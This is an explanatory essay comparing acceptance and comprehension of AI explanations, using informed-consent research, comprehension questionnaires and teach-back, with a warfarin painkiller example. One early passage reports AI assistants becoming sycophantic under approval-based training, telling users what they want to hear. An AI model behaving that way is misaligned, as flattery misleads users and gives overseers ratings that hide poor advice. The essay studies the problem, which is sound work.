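# Testing whether users understand AI explanations rather than merely accept them

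## What is the difference between accepting an explanation and understanding it?

People can agree with advice from a doctor, a lawyer or an AI system, and even follow it, without understanding it. Acceptance means that a person agrees with, approves of or acts on what they were told, whether or not they understood it. Comprehension means what the person can correctly state, infer or apply, as shown by a scored test. Medical researchers have studied the gap between the two for decades in work on informed consent, the requirement that patients know what a treatment involves before their permission counts. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI outputs intelligible to users, have encountered it more recently. The difference matters for AI assistants because companies train them partly on users' ratings, which measure acceptance. Whether training on comprehension would make assistants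 flatter users less is an open question.

### One piece of advice, four outcomes

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, sprains an ankle and asks an AI assistant what to take for the pain. The assistant advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. This is sound advice. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients to avoid aspirin and ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved them. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, though taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may also slow clotting. Harvard Health's *Arthritis pain relief while taking warfarin* explains that ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding because it can erode the stomach lining and makes blood less likely to clot by a different mechanism from warfarin's.

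*Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk of major bleeding, stroke and systemic embolism?* compared 3,177 British patients on an anticoagulant alone with 3,177 similar patients who were also prescribed a painkiller in the same class as ibuprofen. Patients prescribed both drugs had major bleeding at about 2.8 times the rate of those on an anticoagulant alone.

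The person with the sprained ankle may accept or reject the assistant's advice, and may or may not understand it.

| | Understands | Does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts** | Skips the ibuprofen, and the naproxen too, knowing that both drugs promote bleeding | Skips the ibuprofen and takes naproxen from the same cupboard |
| **Rejects** | Takes ibuprofen because a doctor who knows about the warfarin has approved it | Takes ibuprofen, thinking that a blood thinner has nothing to do with an ankle |

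Both people in the top row may give a thumbs-up, although one is safe and the other has just taken a drug with the same risks as ibuprofen. A developer who looks at the ratings sees two satisfied users. A thumbs-down is just as ambiguous, since it could come from either person in the bottom row.

Developers care about those button presses because they use them to train models. Approval training adjusts a model towards replies that people rate highly or prefer to others, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or already believe, at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably helped to make an update of its GPT-4o model sycophantic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain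 and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-ups at a higher rate than the baseline. The study did not test what those users had understood.

### What informed consent requires

Medicine has been trying for longer to tell the two people in the top row apart. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, list five elements of informed consent on which most writers agree. Suppose a surgeon proposes a knee operation. The surgeon must tell the patient what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are (disclosure). The patient must be able to make this decision at this time (capacity, or competence), which clinicians assess by looking at several distinct abilities. The patient must also grasp what the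 surgeon said (understanding), decide free of pressure (voluntariness) and give permission (authorisation).

A signature on a consent form is evidence only that the patient gave permission. A patient can sign without reading the form, or under pressure from a relative. The UK Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* treats written consent as evidence of consent, which is still invalid if the patient lacked information, capacity or freedom. NSW Health's *Consent to Medical and Healthcare Treatment Manual* likewise treats the "mere mechanical signing" of a form as having limited value. Faden and Beauchamp go further, arguing that a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders as a child submits to a head teacher has assented but has not authorised anything, because authorising means knowingly using one's own authority to let someone else act.

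Faden and Beauchamp conclude that "informed consent" can mean either an autonomous authorisation given with substantial understanding or consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees, after long discussion, to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is legally void. The opposite case, valid paperwork with little understanding, should worry anyone who reads user ratings. Faden and Beauchamp also report a survey in which 21% of the American public had no understanding of what the term "informed consent" meant. One of the most common answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever the doctor thinks best.

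A patient who understands an operation and turns it down gives what Faden and Beauchamp call an informed refusal, and the UK guide warns clinicians against inferring incapacity from an unwise choice. The same applies to AI advice. Someone who takes ibuprofen despite knowing about the bleeding risk has not failed to understand the advice, so a test that marks disagreement as an error would measure obedience rather than understanding.

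On the standard view of informed consent, patients must understand whatever the professional has a duty to disclose. Millum and Bromwich (2021) reject this view in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* They compare two volunteers for a drug trial who both know that the drug has risks A and B, and perhaps others. In the first case, nobody knows of any further risk. In the second, the researcher knows about risk C and conceals it. Only the second volunteer's consent seems invalid, although both understand the same things, so the fault must lie in the concealment. On their account, a volunteer needs to understand three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. Consent in much existing research would then be valid even where participants misunderstood other facts about the trial. Millum and Bromwich cite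 a survey by Joffe and colleagues in which 29% of American cancer patients in trials wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

### Satisfied participants and doubtful staff

*An evaluation of the process of informed consent* (O'Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed research participants and people who seek their consent in Ireland and the UK. Of 169 people who had taken part in medical research, 59% were very satisfied with the experience of learning about the study and signing the consent form, and another 35% were satisfied. 45% thought they had understood very well, 28% well and 20% fairly well. Only nine found the information leaflet and consent form hard or very hard.

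The 115 research staff were less sure. When asked what made consent discussions difficult, 56% picked patients' trouble with complex information, and 63% said the documents were too long or too complicated. Nearly half thought such leaflets were fairly or very hard for participants in general.

The survey can't show whether participants understood, because O'Sullivan and colleagues did not test anyone's comprehension. The staff were also not describing the same participants, and more than half of the participants had signed over a year before. The survey does show that nearly all participants can be satisfied while staff have serious doubts, but neither group's impressions are enough to settle who is right. That requires measuring satisfaction and testing understanding in the same people. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite one such case, Hietanen's survey of 261 participants in a cancer trial,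 in which 91% were satisfied with how difficult the information was and 51% had misunderstood randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment.

The way staff check understanding helps explain why such misunderstandings persist. Among the 101 who said they checked, 88% asked participants whether they had understood. Only 35% used teach-back, in which participants explain the information in their own words. Nusbaum and colleagues, in a paper the survey cites, objected to the first method because people who have misunderstood something have difficulty recognizing that they have.

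### Five measures and the questions behind them

Asking people "did you understand?" measures perceived understanding, which is how well they say they understood. Researchers often report it alongside satisfaction and trust, and all three can be mistaken for comprehension if readers look only at the name of the scale. The wording of the questions is a better guide to what a scale measures. Some of the questions below come from questionnaires used in explainable AI, and the others fit the warfarin case.

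| What it measures | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Will you do what the assistant suggested? |
| Satisfaction | Do you agree that the explanation is satisfying and has enough detail? |
| Trust | Do you agree that you can count on the app to be correct all the time? |
| Perceived understanding | Do you agree that, from the explanation, you understand how the tool works? |
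| Comprehension | You have naproxen at home. Can you take it tonight, and why or why not? |

Only the last question can be answered incorrectly. The satisfaction and perceived-understanding questions both come from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues (2018) set out in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Users rate its statements from "I disagree" to "I agree strongly", starting with the one about understanding how the tool works. A high total may therefore reflect pleasure with an explanation, a feeling of having followed it, or both, but it is weak evidence that the user could apply the explanation.

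The trust question, from a separate scale reproduced in *Features of Explainability* (2022), has a different problem. No AI assistant is always correct, so a user who understood that would have to disagree with the statement and would get a lower trust score for answering correctly. Higher trust scores are an improvement only when the system is reliable enough to justify them.

*Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) separates comprehension from confidence (how sure people are that they understand) and from contentment (how reliable and informative they find the explanation). Its definition of comprehension also includes knowing what an explanation leaves out. By this definition, a user with the sprained ankle who notices that the assistant never mentioned a paracetamol limit has understood the reply better than one who could recite it word for word but thought it was complete.

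*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) quotes a review by Lopes and colleagues, who found that much of the literature on AI explanations evaluates user satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. Testing what users believe about the system is less subjective, and its results are easier to compare across studies. It also takes more work, because someone has to write the questions and decide which answers are correct. Consent researchers have had to do the same for their comprehension questionnaires.

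### What there is to understand

A user can understand an AI assistant's advice, the reasons for it, or the way the system behaves, so a comprehension test needs to specify which of these it measures.

Understanding the advice means knowing to take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, and not too much of it. Understanding the reasons means knowing that ibuprofen can injure the stomach and that it hinders clotting further in someone already taking warfarin. A person who knows the reasons can deal with cases the assistant never mentioned, such as avoiding naproxen or recognizing black, tarry stools as a warning sign. Beauchamp and Childress's longer list of the elements of consent, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements*, allows for a similar distinction. It requires the patient to understand both the information disclosed and the plan that the professional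 recommends.

Understanding the system is a separate matter. It includes knowing that the assistant answered from what the user typed, that it may have no information about what else they take, and that it can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, calls a user's knowledge about the system a mental model and distinguishes it from trust and performance. It also cites a proposal by Kim that good explanations should enable users to answer counterfactual questions about the AI. For example, a person who knows all about stomach linings may still not know whether the assistant would have recommended ibuprofen if the user hadn't mentioned warfarin.

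Consent researchers mostly ask about the treatment or the study, which corresponds to the advice and its reasons, while the questionnaires from explainable AI cover "how the app works". Doing well on one kind of question is weak evidence that a user would do well on the other. If the assistant had wrongly approved the ibuprofen, a user who understood the reply perfectly would be in more danger than one who hadn't followed it. To catch the mistake, that user would need some understanding of the system or some knowledge from elsewhere.

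### Where the comparison with consent is loose

Consent is permission for someone else to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as one person consenting to another person's doing something to them. For example, a patient's permission makes it legitimate for a surgeon to operate. In the ankle case, only the user acts, by taking the tablet or not, so the assistant doesn't need permission.

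Millum and Bromwich can set a low standard for understanding because they are asking when a person has successfully waived a right. The user with the sprained ankle needs to avoid a bleed, not to waive a right, and a half-understood answer can lead to a bleed even if the assistant was candid. So even if Millum and Bromwich are correct about clinical trials, their argument doesn't justify a lower standard of understanding for advice.

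Users of an AI assistant also often never explicitly agree to an explanation. A hospital patient signs or declines a form, but a user may read the reply and close the window without saying yes or no. The developer then has to guess whether the user accepted the explanation from a rating, if there is one, or from later behaviour, which the developer seldom sees. Developers also have no agreed list of what a user ought to know after asking a question about painkillers, whereas a comprehension test in medical research can draw on the 26 items of information that international guidelines require researchers to provide.

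Informed choice, a concept from health research, fits better. In one definition cited in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026), an informed choice rests on relevant knowledge, agrees with the person's values and leads to action. Some of the researchers cited in the paper prefer it to informed consent for screening programmes, where people decide whether to attend, perhaps without speaking to a professional first. That is much closer to the situation of someone reading an AI's reply at home. However, Sprosen and colleagues examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure informed choice.

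How closely the comparison with signed consent holds depends on what the assistant does. If it offers to order the painkillers itself and the user clicks "confirm", the assistant is acting on the user's permission, and the click raises the same question as a signature, which is whether the person understood what they agreed to.

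## How do consent researchers test recall and comprehension?

Consent researchers test comprehension by asking people questions about the treatment or trial and scoring the answers. Some questions only ask people to recognise a true statement. Others ask them to recall the information from memory, or to work out what it means in a new situation. A score of 75% can therefore mean different things, depending on the type of question, how easily people could guess the answers and how long after the explanation they took the test.

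### Recognising the right answer

True/false quizzes are the least demanding tests. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) analysed 5,555 such quizzes from a Botswana trial of whether longer treatment with the drug isoniazid would prevent tuberculosis in adults with HIV. Volunteers judged 20 statements, such as "I can refuse to continue in the study at any time", and needed at least 16 correct answers to join. Anyone who failed discussed the study again with a nurse and had one more attempt.

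Of the participants, 80% passed the comprehension test on their first attempt. Nearly everyone knew that the study would last three years, and about 77% knew that they could leave it. Fewer understood that they would not be able to tell the placebo, a dummy pill, from the drug. Only about 65% correctly rejected the statement "I will know whether I am taking a sugar pill".

Chaisson and colleagues acknowledge that people can guess the answers to such a quiz, or repeat what they heard without understanding it. As an article in Applied Clinical Trials explains, multiple-choice questions test recognition rather than recall, because the correct answer is among the options. People might score lower if they had to answer from memory.

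A wrong answer can also come from a bad question. One statement in the Botswana quiz was that the medicine carried a very small chance of liver damage. In the Setswana version, the statement was that the medicine would help protect the liver, which changed the correct answer from true to false. The researchers found the mistake only when they analysed the data, and had to rescore the answers. Five of the eight translators who checked the Setswana version also thought readers could take "sugar pill" to mean a pill for diabetes.

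### Correcting for guesses

Someone who knows nothing will get about half of a true/false quiz right, and about a quarter of a quiz with four options per question. Researchers can correct for this. Let p be the proportion of correct answers, c the chance of guessing correctly, and k the proportion of answers that people actually know. People get the answers they know, plus a fraction c of the rest:

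p = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives the correction:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

A raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%, on true/false items. With four options it becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%.

Someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would, on average, score 80%, the Botswana pass mark. Someone who guessed all 20 answers would have less than a 1% chance of passing. But someone who knew 12 and guessed the other eight would have about a 64% chance on the first attempt, and about an 87% chance over two attempts even if the nurse taught them nothing in between.

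The formula works only if people either know the answer or guess at random, so it fails when they hold a mistaken belief. One statement in the Botswana quiz was that participants who stopped taking the study medication would no longer receive it. Only 44% of those who took the quiz in Setswana answered correctly, which the formula converts to minus 12%. That is worse than random guessing would typically produce, so many of them must have misread the statement or believed something false. An "unsure" option causes a different problem, because people who choose it aren't guessing.

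### Scoring recall and understanding separately

Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008) tried to measure recall and understanding separately in *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*. They questioned 192 South African mothers who had agreed within the previous hour to let researchers take blood from their babies for a tuberculosis study. To test recall, they asked nine questions with three options each, one of which matched the consent document. To test understanding, they asked the mothers to mark eight statements as true, false or not sure.

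The median score was 66.7% for recall and 75% for understanding. It would be odd if the mothers had understood more than they remembered, and guessing may explain the difference. Correcting for guessing, with a chance rate of one third for recall and one half for understanding, lowers both medians to 50%. But if mothers who didn't know the answer spread their responses evenly over "true", "false" and "not sure", the understanding score falls only to 62.5%, so the raw scores alone can't establish whether recall or understanding was higher.

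The understanding items were also mixed. Three concerned what to do if the blood test bruised the baby, which required mothers to apply what they had heard. Most mothers (88%) knew not to call the police, but only 68% knew to speak to the clinic nurse. Other items concerned motives. Mothers earned a point for denying that they had joined for a free hamper of toiletries, and another for saying that they would take part again, so one who understood everything but regretted joining would have lost a point.

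The mothers' answers about benefits were inconsistent. 73% agreed that they had enrolled their babies even though the babies would get no extra treatment, while 45% agreed that they had enrolled their babies because the babies might get better treatment. At least 18% must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they tended to agree with whatever they read.

Mothers who had completed Grade 7 had about five times the odds of scoring at least 75% on recall, but schooling did not predict their understanding scores. A test with only recall questions might therefore have underrated how well the less educated mothers understood.

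### Separating knowledge from willingness

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, one of the instruments that Sprosen and colleagues examined, assesses the choices of people who have been offered a screening test. They answer eight multiple-choice questions about the test and rate their attitude to it on four scales, and researchers then record whether they take it. Someone with good knowledge who dislikes the test and declines it counts as having made an informed choice, but someone who likes the test and takes it while knowing little about it does not.

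This composite measure treats refusal fairly, but some of its cut-offs are crude. Good knowledge means a score above 4, so the answer to a single question can determine whether a choice is classed as informed. Sprosen and colleagues also report criticism that researchers set different standards for good knowledge and that the measure does not account for how people deliberated.

### Open questions and interviews

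Open questions require participants to produce an answer rather than recognise one. In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) combined open and closed questions in what became known as the Digitised Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire (DICCQ). Interviewers with laptops asked participants 26 questions in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Seven closed and ten multiple-choice questions tested recall, while nine open questions tested understanding, which the researchers defined as the ability to interpret or respond to such questions correctly.

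They used the questionnaire in an experiment with 311 adults who were joining a malaria trial. Half learned about the trial from a video with acted scenes, and the others from staff who explained it aloud. The median score was 64% with the video and 40% without. This score combines recall and understanding questions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was in each.

The focus groups that followed give a better idea of what participants understood. Most people who had heard the standard explanation felt strongly that it was morally wrong to leave before the end of the trial, whereas most of those who had watched the video said they were free to go. Someone who felt obliged to stay could still correctly mark "I can leave at any time" as true. One participant compared the dark urine that the drug can cause to *wonjo*, a red hibiscus drink, which he could not have done in answer to a closed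 question.

Such answers take longer to collect, and someone has to judge them. The interviewer may also affect what participants say. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) cites a review by Tam and colleagues, which found that in 58.5% of interviews participants couldn't tell whether the interviewer was one of the trial's own investigators. People may be reluctant to admit confusion to someone who is running the trial.

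### What people know and what they think they know

Joffe and colleagues published the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) in 2001 for American cancer trials. It covers the eight elements of consent in US federal regulations. *Informed consent in oncology clinical trials* (Schumacher, Sikov and colleagues, 2017) lists these as purpose and procedures, risks, benefits, alternatives, confidentiality, compensation for injury, contacts and voluntary participation. Part A measures comprehension, mostly by recognition, with 20 statements to which people respond "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". Part B measures perceived understanding by asking people to rate how well they understood 14 aspects of the trial, from "I didn't understand this at all" to "I understood this very well".

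Each part has a score out of 100. In the original scoring of Part A, a correct answer earns 100 points, "unsure" earns 50 and a wrong answer earns 0, so someone who answers "unsure" to every question scores 50.

Shiono, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures*, gave a shortened questionnaire to 376 women in a Japanese trial of breast cancer screening. The average scores were similar, at 78.2 for knowledge and 82.2 for perceived understanding, but the answers about risk suggest that many women overestimated their understanding. Only 14.1% correctly disagreed that the trial carried no additional risks or discomforts, while 78.2% said they had generally or fully understood the risks. The gap was smaller for compensation for injury, where 33% answered correctly and 45% thought they had understood.

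The risk statement is awkward because the correct answer is to disagree with a negative. But 87.8% of the women correctly disagreed with another negative statement, about whether their doctors had offered alternatives, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

The two parts also differ in how consistently people answer them. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely answers to different items rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. In the Japanese study it was 0.57 for Part A and 0.89 for Part B. A low value is less worrying for a knowledge test like Part A, since someone can know about randomisation without knowing who pays for an injury. The high value for Part B may reflect a general feeling of having understood that people apply to every topic.

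People who agree to join a trial can feel that they understand it better than those who decline, without generally knowing more about it. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, sent QuIC to men in Sweden who had just joined or declined a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer, and 80 replied. Those who had joined rated their understanding higher on every item in Part B, significantly so on four. The groups differed on only three of the 20 knowledge items, and on one of those the men who had declined did better. The men who had declined were more likely to know that neither treatment had been proven better, although they felt less sure that they had understood which treatments were experimental.

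Brandberg and colleagues suggest that feeling well informed may have helped some men decide to join, or that men overestimated their understanding because they had joined. Either way, self-ratings would have made the participants look better informed than they were. Both groups did badly on risk, and only 12% of all the men correctly answered the question about additional risks and discomforts.

Studies that compare the two measures person by person find weak agreement or none:

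- Joffe and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation between the two parts of QuIC, according to Dellson, Carlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Patients' and physicians' disagreement on patients' understanding of clinical cancer trial information*.
- Dellson and colleagues themselves found no significant correlation between knowledge and self-ratings among 46 Swedish cancer patients. Doctors' ratings of the same patients did not correlate with knowledge either.
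- Atal and Dunne (2018), in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences*, gave QuIC to 15 participants in a diabetes trial, who averaged 72 for knowledge and 92 for perceived understanding. Their individual scores correlate at only about 0.2. The person who knew least, with a score of 62, gave a self-rating of 93.
- Bertoli and colleagues, whose study Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, found that 51% of 105 Argentine patients rated their knowledge of a trial as high, while 14% showed a high level when tested.

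Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. The median patient in the study by Dellson and colleagues got 11 of 12 knowledge questions right, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores are so close together. The questions also covered clinical trials in general, whereas the patients rated their understanding of one particular trial. Fifteen people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Still, none of the studies supports using self-ratings in place of a test.

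### How sound are the questionnaires?

*Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies published up to March 2023. All set out to assess understanding, but they measured a mixture of comprehension, knowledge, recall, perception and satisfaction. The review lists satisfaction as the only thing one Canadian study measured. Only 20 of the 148 reported involving patients, members of the public or other stakeholders in developing their questions.

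The reviewers found 16 instruments with some published evidence of both reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). They judged this evidence against COSMIN, a set of standards for health questionnaires, and rated three instruments as high quality. Of these, only DICCQ consists of questions that participants answer.

| Instrument | Who completes it | Time needed | Rating |
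|---|---|---|---|
| DICCQ | Participants answer questions from an interviewer | 22.4 minutes | High |
| Participatory and Informed Consent tool (PIC) | A researcher scores a recording or transcript of the recruitment discussion | 56 minutes | High |
| Process and Quality of Informed Consent (P-QIC) | An observer rates how well the consent discussion went | Not given | High |
| QuIC | Participants fill in a questionnaire | 7.2 minutes | Low |

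Even these high ratings rest on narrow evidence. DICCQ's developers validated it mainly among people with low literacy in the Gambia, and P-QIC's developer tested it on scripted videos with volunteer actors. In addition, P-QIC measures how well someone conducted the discussion, and a well-conducted discussion does not guarantee that the patient understood it.

QuIC was the most widely used instrument, perhaps because it is quick. Faisal and colleagues rate it low in their abstract and comparison of instruments, but moderate in their conclusion. The low rating mostly reflects a lack of evidence. The original validation used small samples to check whether people gave the same answers twice, and did not include a factor analysis, which would show whether the items group together as intended. By contrast, a questionnaire called ICQ-4 failed a test because its internal consistency fell below 0.70.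 A researcher could still reasonably use QuIC to identify which facts people missed, but its total score is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular person understood enough.

The reviewers count the Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test's correlations with tests of intelligence and school achievement as evidence that the test is valid, but this evidence is ambiguous. People with stronger verbal skills probably do understand consent forms better. However, the same correlations would appear if the test rewarded them for expressing themselves well.

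### Which parts of consent people understand

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska compared 14 studies that tested understanding with questionnaires. The table gives the lowest and highest results for each element.

| Element | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw | 63–100% |
| Voluntary participation | 54–96% |
| Benefits | 35–97% |
| Placebo | 13–87% |
| Randomisation | 10–96% |
| Risks and side effects | 7–100% |

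The range for benefits excludes the review's figure for South African mothers, because the review mistakenly reports that 51.3% understood the benefits. In the study by Minnies and colleagues, 51.3% was the share who wrongly believed that the study would protect their babies against tuberculosis. Only 36.7% knew that there were no immediate benefits, barely above the one third expected from guessing among three options.

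The ranges are too wide for an average to mean much. They come from different trials, populations and question formats, and results can vary widely even within one study. In Mali, for example, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. The low ends of the ranges suggest that people usually know they can refuse or leave, but understand randomisation, placebos and risks much less reliably. Someone can therefore score well overall without understanding facts that might have changed their mind.

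### When to ask

In the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested people at times ranging from before they consented to years afterwards. A late test measures what people know by then, which may be less than they understood when they consented if they have forgotten some of it, or more if taking part has taught them something.

Researchers in Botswana began repeating a trial's comprehension quiz every six months. The pass rate fell from 80% at enrolment to 63% on the second quiz, then rose to 72%, 76% and 86% on the next three. The rise doesn't show that people remember more as time passes, because nurses went over the material with participants after the later quizzes, and those who understood the trial best may have been the most likely to stay in it. The last figure is also based on only 28 people.

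The results for individual questions are more informative. Participants had more than three times the odds of correctly answering the question about urine samples on the second quiz than on the first, and they also did better on the question about blood tests. Regular clinic visits may have taught them about both. Their odds of knowing that the drug could cause nausea fell by about 70%, and their odds of answering correctly about liver damage halved. Many participants would never have experienced either of these side effects.

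In the Gambia, Afolabi and colleagues retested participants over 28 days and projected that the typical participant would fall below half of their first score after 67 days if they had watched the video and 41 days if they had not.

Forgetting makes results hard to interpret when participants are tested long after they consent. Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall*, questioned participants in a Swedish online alcohol trial two months after they had joined, and about half replied. Twenty percent did not remember reading that the trial had two groups. When asked which group they were in, 64% of the control group and 50% of the intervention group answered correctly. Some of the others may never have read the information, while some may have understood it, made a sensible decision and later forgotten the details,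 which would not weaken their consent.

Closed-book tests can also understate understanding because people outside a test can look things up. Of the 14 studies in the 2021 review, only one, by Ponzio and colleagues, let participants search the consent document for answers. Its results ranged from 35% to 97% on benefits and from 7% to 100% on risks, largely depending on whether people found the relevant passage. An open-book test thus measures whether someone can find and use information, which is closer to what a patient does with a leaflet at home or a user does with an AI's reply still on the screen. It also makes copying easy, so the questions have to require more than repeating a sentence.

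Testing people before they consent leaves time to correct what they have misunderstood. Faisal and colleagues found only 12 studies that tested people before consent. In a study in Botswana, volunteers had to pass a quiz before they could enrol. Of those who failed the first quiz, 342 passed the second after talking to a nurse, while 25 failed again and could not join. The 342 were still more likely than other participants to fail later quizzes.

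## What does asking people to explain it back show?

Teach-back can uncover misunderstandings that nobody thought to write a question about, because patients use their own words. Clinicians mostly use it to improve understanding, though, and a method that improves understanding doesn't necessarily measure it well.

### How teach-back works

The clinician:

1. explains a few points in plain language;
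2. asks the patient to explain them back in their own words;
3. compares the answer with what the patient needs to know;
4. explains anything missing or wrong again, preferably in a different way;
5. asks again, and keeps going until the patient gets it right.

In *Application of Teach-back health education combined with continuity care* (2025), nurses working with patients recovering from knee injuries prepared their questions in advance and covered three to five points in up to 30 minutes. When the patient has to learn a physical skill, such as measuring out a syrup, the clinician can ask for a demonstration instead. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı call this "show-back" in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (2026).

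Asking "Do you understand?" is not teach-back. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality, warns that patients are likely to say yes whether they understand or not. Coleman (2026), a family physician, makes the same complaint about another common question in the talk *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"*.

Repeating the clinician's words isn't enough either, because people can repeat a sentence without thinking about what it means. The National Quality Forum, an American standards body, wants patients to use everyday words to describe their health problem, the treatment, and its risks, benefits and alternatives. Its guidance, which MDedge reproduces, says patients should show they understand rather than pass a quiz or repeat what they heard.

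The same guidance suggests that clinicians introduce the request by saying something like "It's my job to explain things clearly". If the patient then gets something wrong, the fault lies with the explanation, so the patient has less reason to feel embarrassed or to bluff. Şenol and colleagues likewise point out that teach-back is meant to check how clearly the professional communicated, not how good the patient's memory is.

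### A good answer that hides a mistake

Suppose a pharmacist gives the person with the sprained ankle the same advice, mentions the risk of bleeding, and then asks the person to explain the advice back. The person says, "I can't have ibuprofen with my warfarin, because together they could make me bleed. So I'll take paracetamol." The answer is fluent and correct, and many pharmacists would stop there.

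This pharmacist asks, "How would you know if you were bleeding?" The person replies, "I'd see it. But I haven't broken the skin, so I suppose one or two ibuprofen wouldn't hurt." The person has been picturing blood coming from the ankle. The pharmacist says, "I didn't explain that very well," and then explains that the bleeding could be in the stomach, where nobody would see it, and that black, tarry stools can be a sign of it.

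The pharmacist checks again with a new question: "What will you do if the paracetamol isn't enough?" This time the person says, "Ring you, and leave the ibuprofen alone, because my stomach could bleed without my knowing."

The first restatement hid the mistake because the pharmacist and the patient both said "bleed" but meant different things. Asking for another restatement would probably have produced the same sentence. The follow-up question revealed the mistake because the patient had to use the information to answer it.

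A consent study suggests that a gap between recalling facts and drawing inferences from them is common. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (2025), participants correctly answered about 90% of the factual questions about a study, but only about 35% correctly answered the one question that required an inference. The results were nearly identical whether people had watched a video or read a form. Because only one question tested inference, its wording may partly explain the low score.

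People can also know what to do without being able to do it. According to AHRQ, many patients who correctly say how much medicine they will take, and when, make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose.

### Explaining can lower people's confidence

Trying to explain something can also show people that they understand it less well than they thought. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered questions that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices.

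How far ratings fell depended on the type of knowledge. They fell less when people had to name capital cities, and hardly at all when people had to describe a procedure, such as baking biscuits, or the plot of a film. People can easily tell whether they know a country's capital, but after years of using a zip, they can feel that they know how it works even if they don't.

If the same applies to medical advice, the person with the sprained ankle would probably realize they didn't know the daily limit for paracetamol, but might not realize they didn't know how ibuprofen causes bleeding until someone asked them to explain it. "Why?" questions would then correct misplaced confidence better than "what?" questions. Lower confidence only changes perceived understanding, though. The person still has to learn the mechanism, which is why teach-back includes another explanation. Someone who understands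 a mechanism but struggles to describe it may also lose confidence without good reason.

### A trial with 575 surgical patients

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink, Prochazka and colleagues, 2010) tested a form of teach-back at seven US Veterans Affairs medical centres. The 575 patients were about to have a hip replacement, their gallbladder or prostate removed, or surgery to clear an artery in the neck. Each went through the consent process with a clinician using a computer program called iMedConsent. For 276 patients, chosen at random, the program also prompted the clinician to ask the patient to repeat back key points, and the patient could not sign until they had done so satisfactorily. All the patients then took a test on their operation.

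Patients scored an average of 71.4% with repeat back and 68.2% without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.03). But the tests had only 23 to 26 questions, so the gain was less than one extra correct answer per patient. The gain was largest for the neck operation, where the averages were 73.4% and 67.7%. Repeat back added 2.6 minutes to the consent process.

The gain may have been small partly because the comparison group already had a good consent process. According to the VA Office of Research and Development's *Benefits of 'Repeat Back' Protocols Within A Computer-Based Informed Consent Program*, the standard program included extensive educational material and standardised information about risks. Repeat back might help more where clinicians explain things badly.

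The patients' own ratings would not have revealed this small gain. Prochazka, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, found that 69% of the repeat-back group and 67% of the others strongly agreed that the consent information was easy to understand. Satisfaction was also similar, at 90% and 87%. The ratings may be too crude to detect a gain of three percentage points.

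The one exception was that 80% of the repeat-back group strongly agreed that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery, compared with 69% of the others (P = 0.01). Perhaps asking patients to repeat the alternatives made clinicians cover them more carefully. However, this was one of seven comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Three successes out of three

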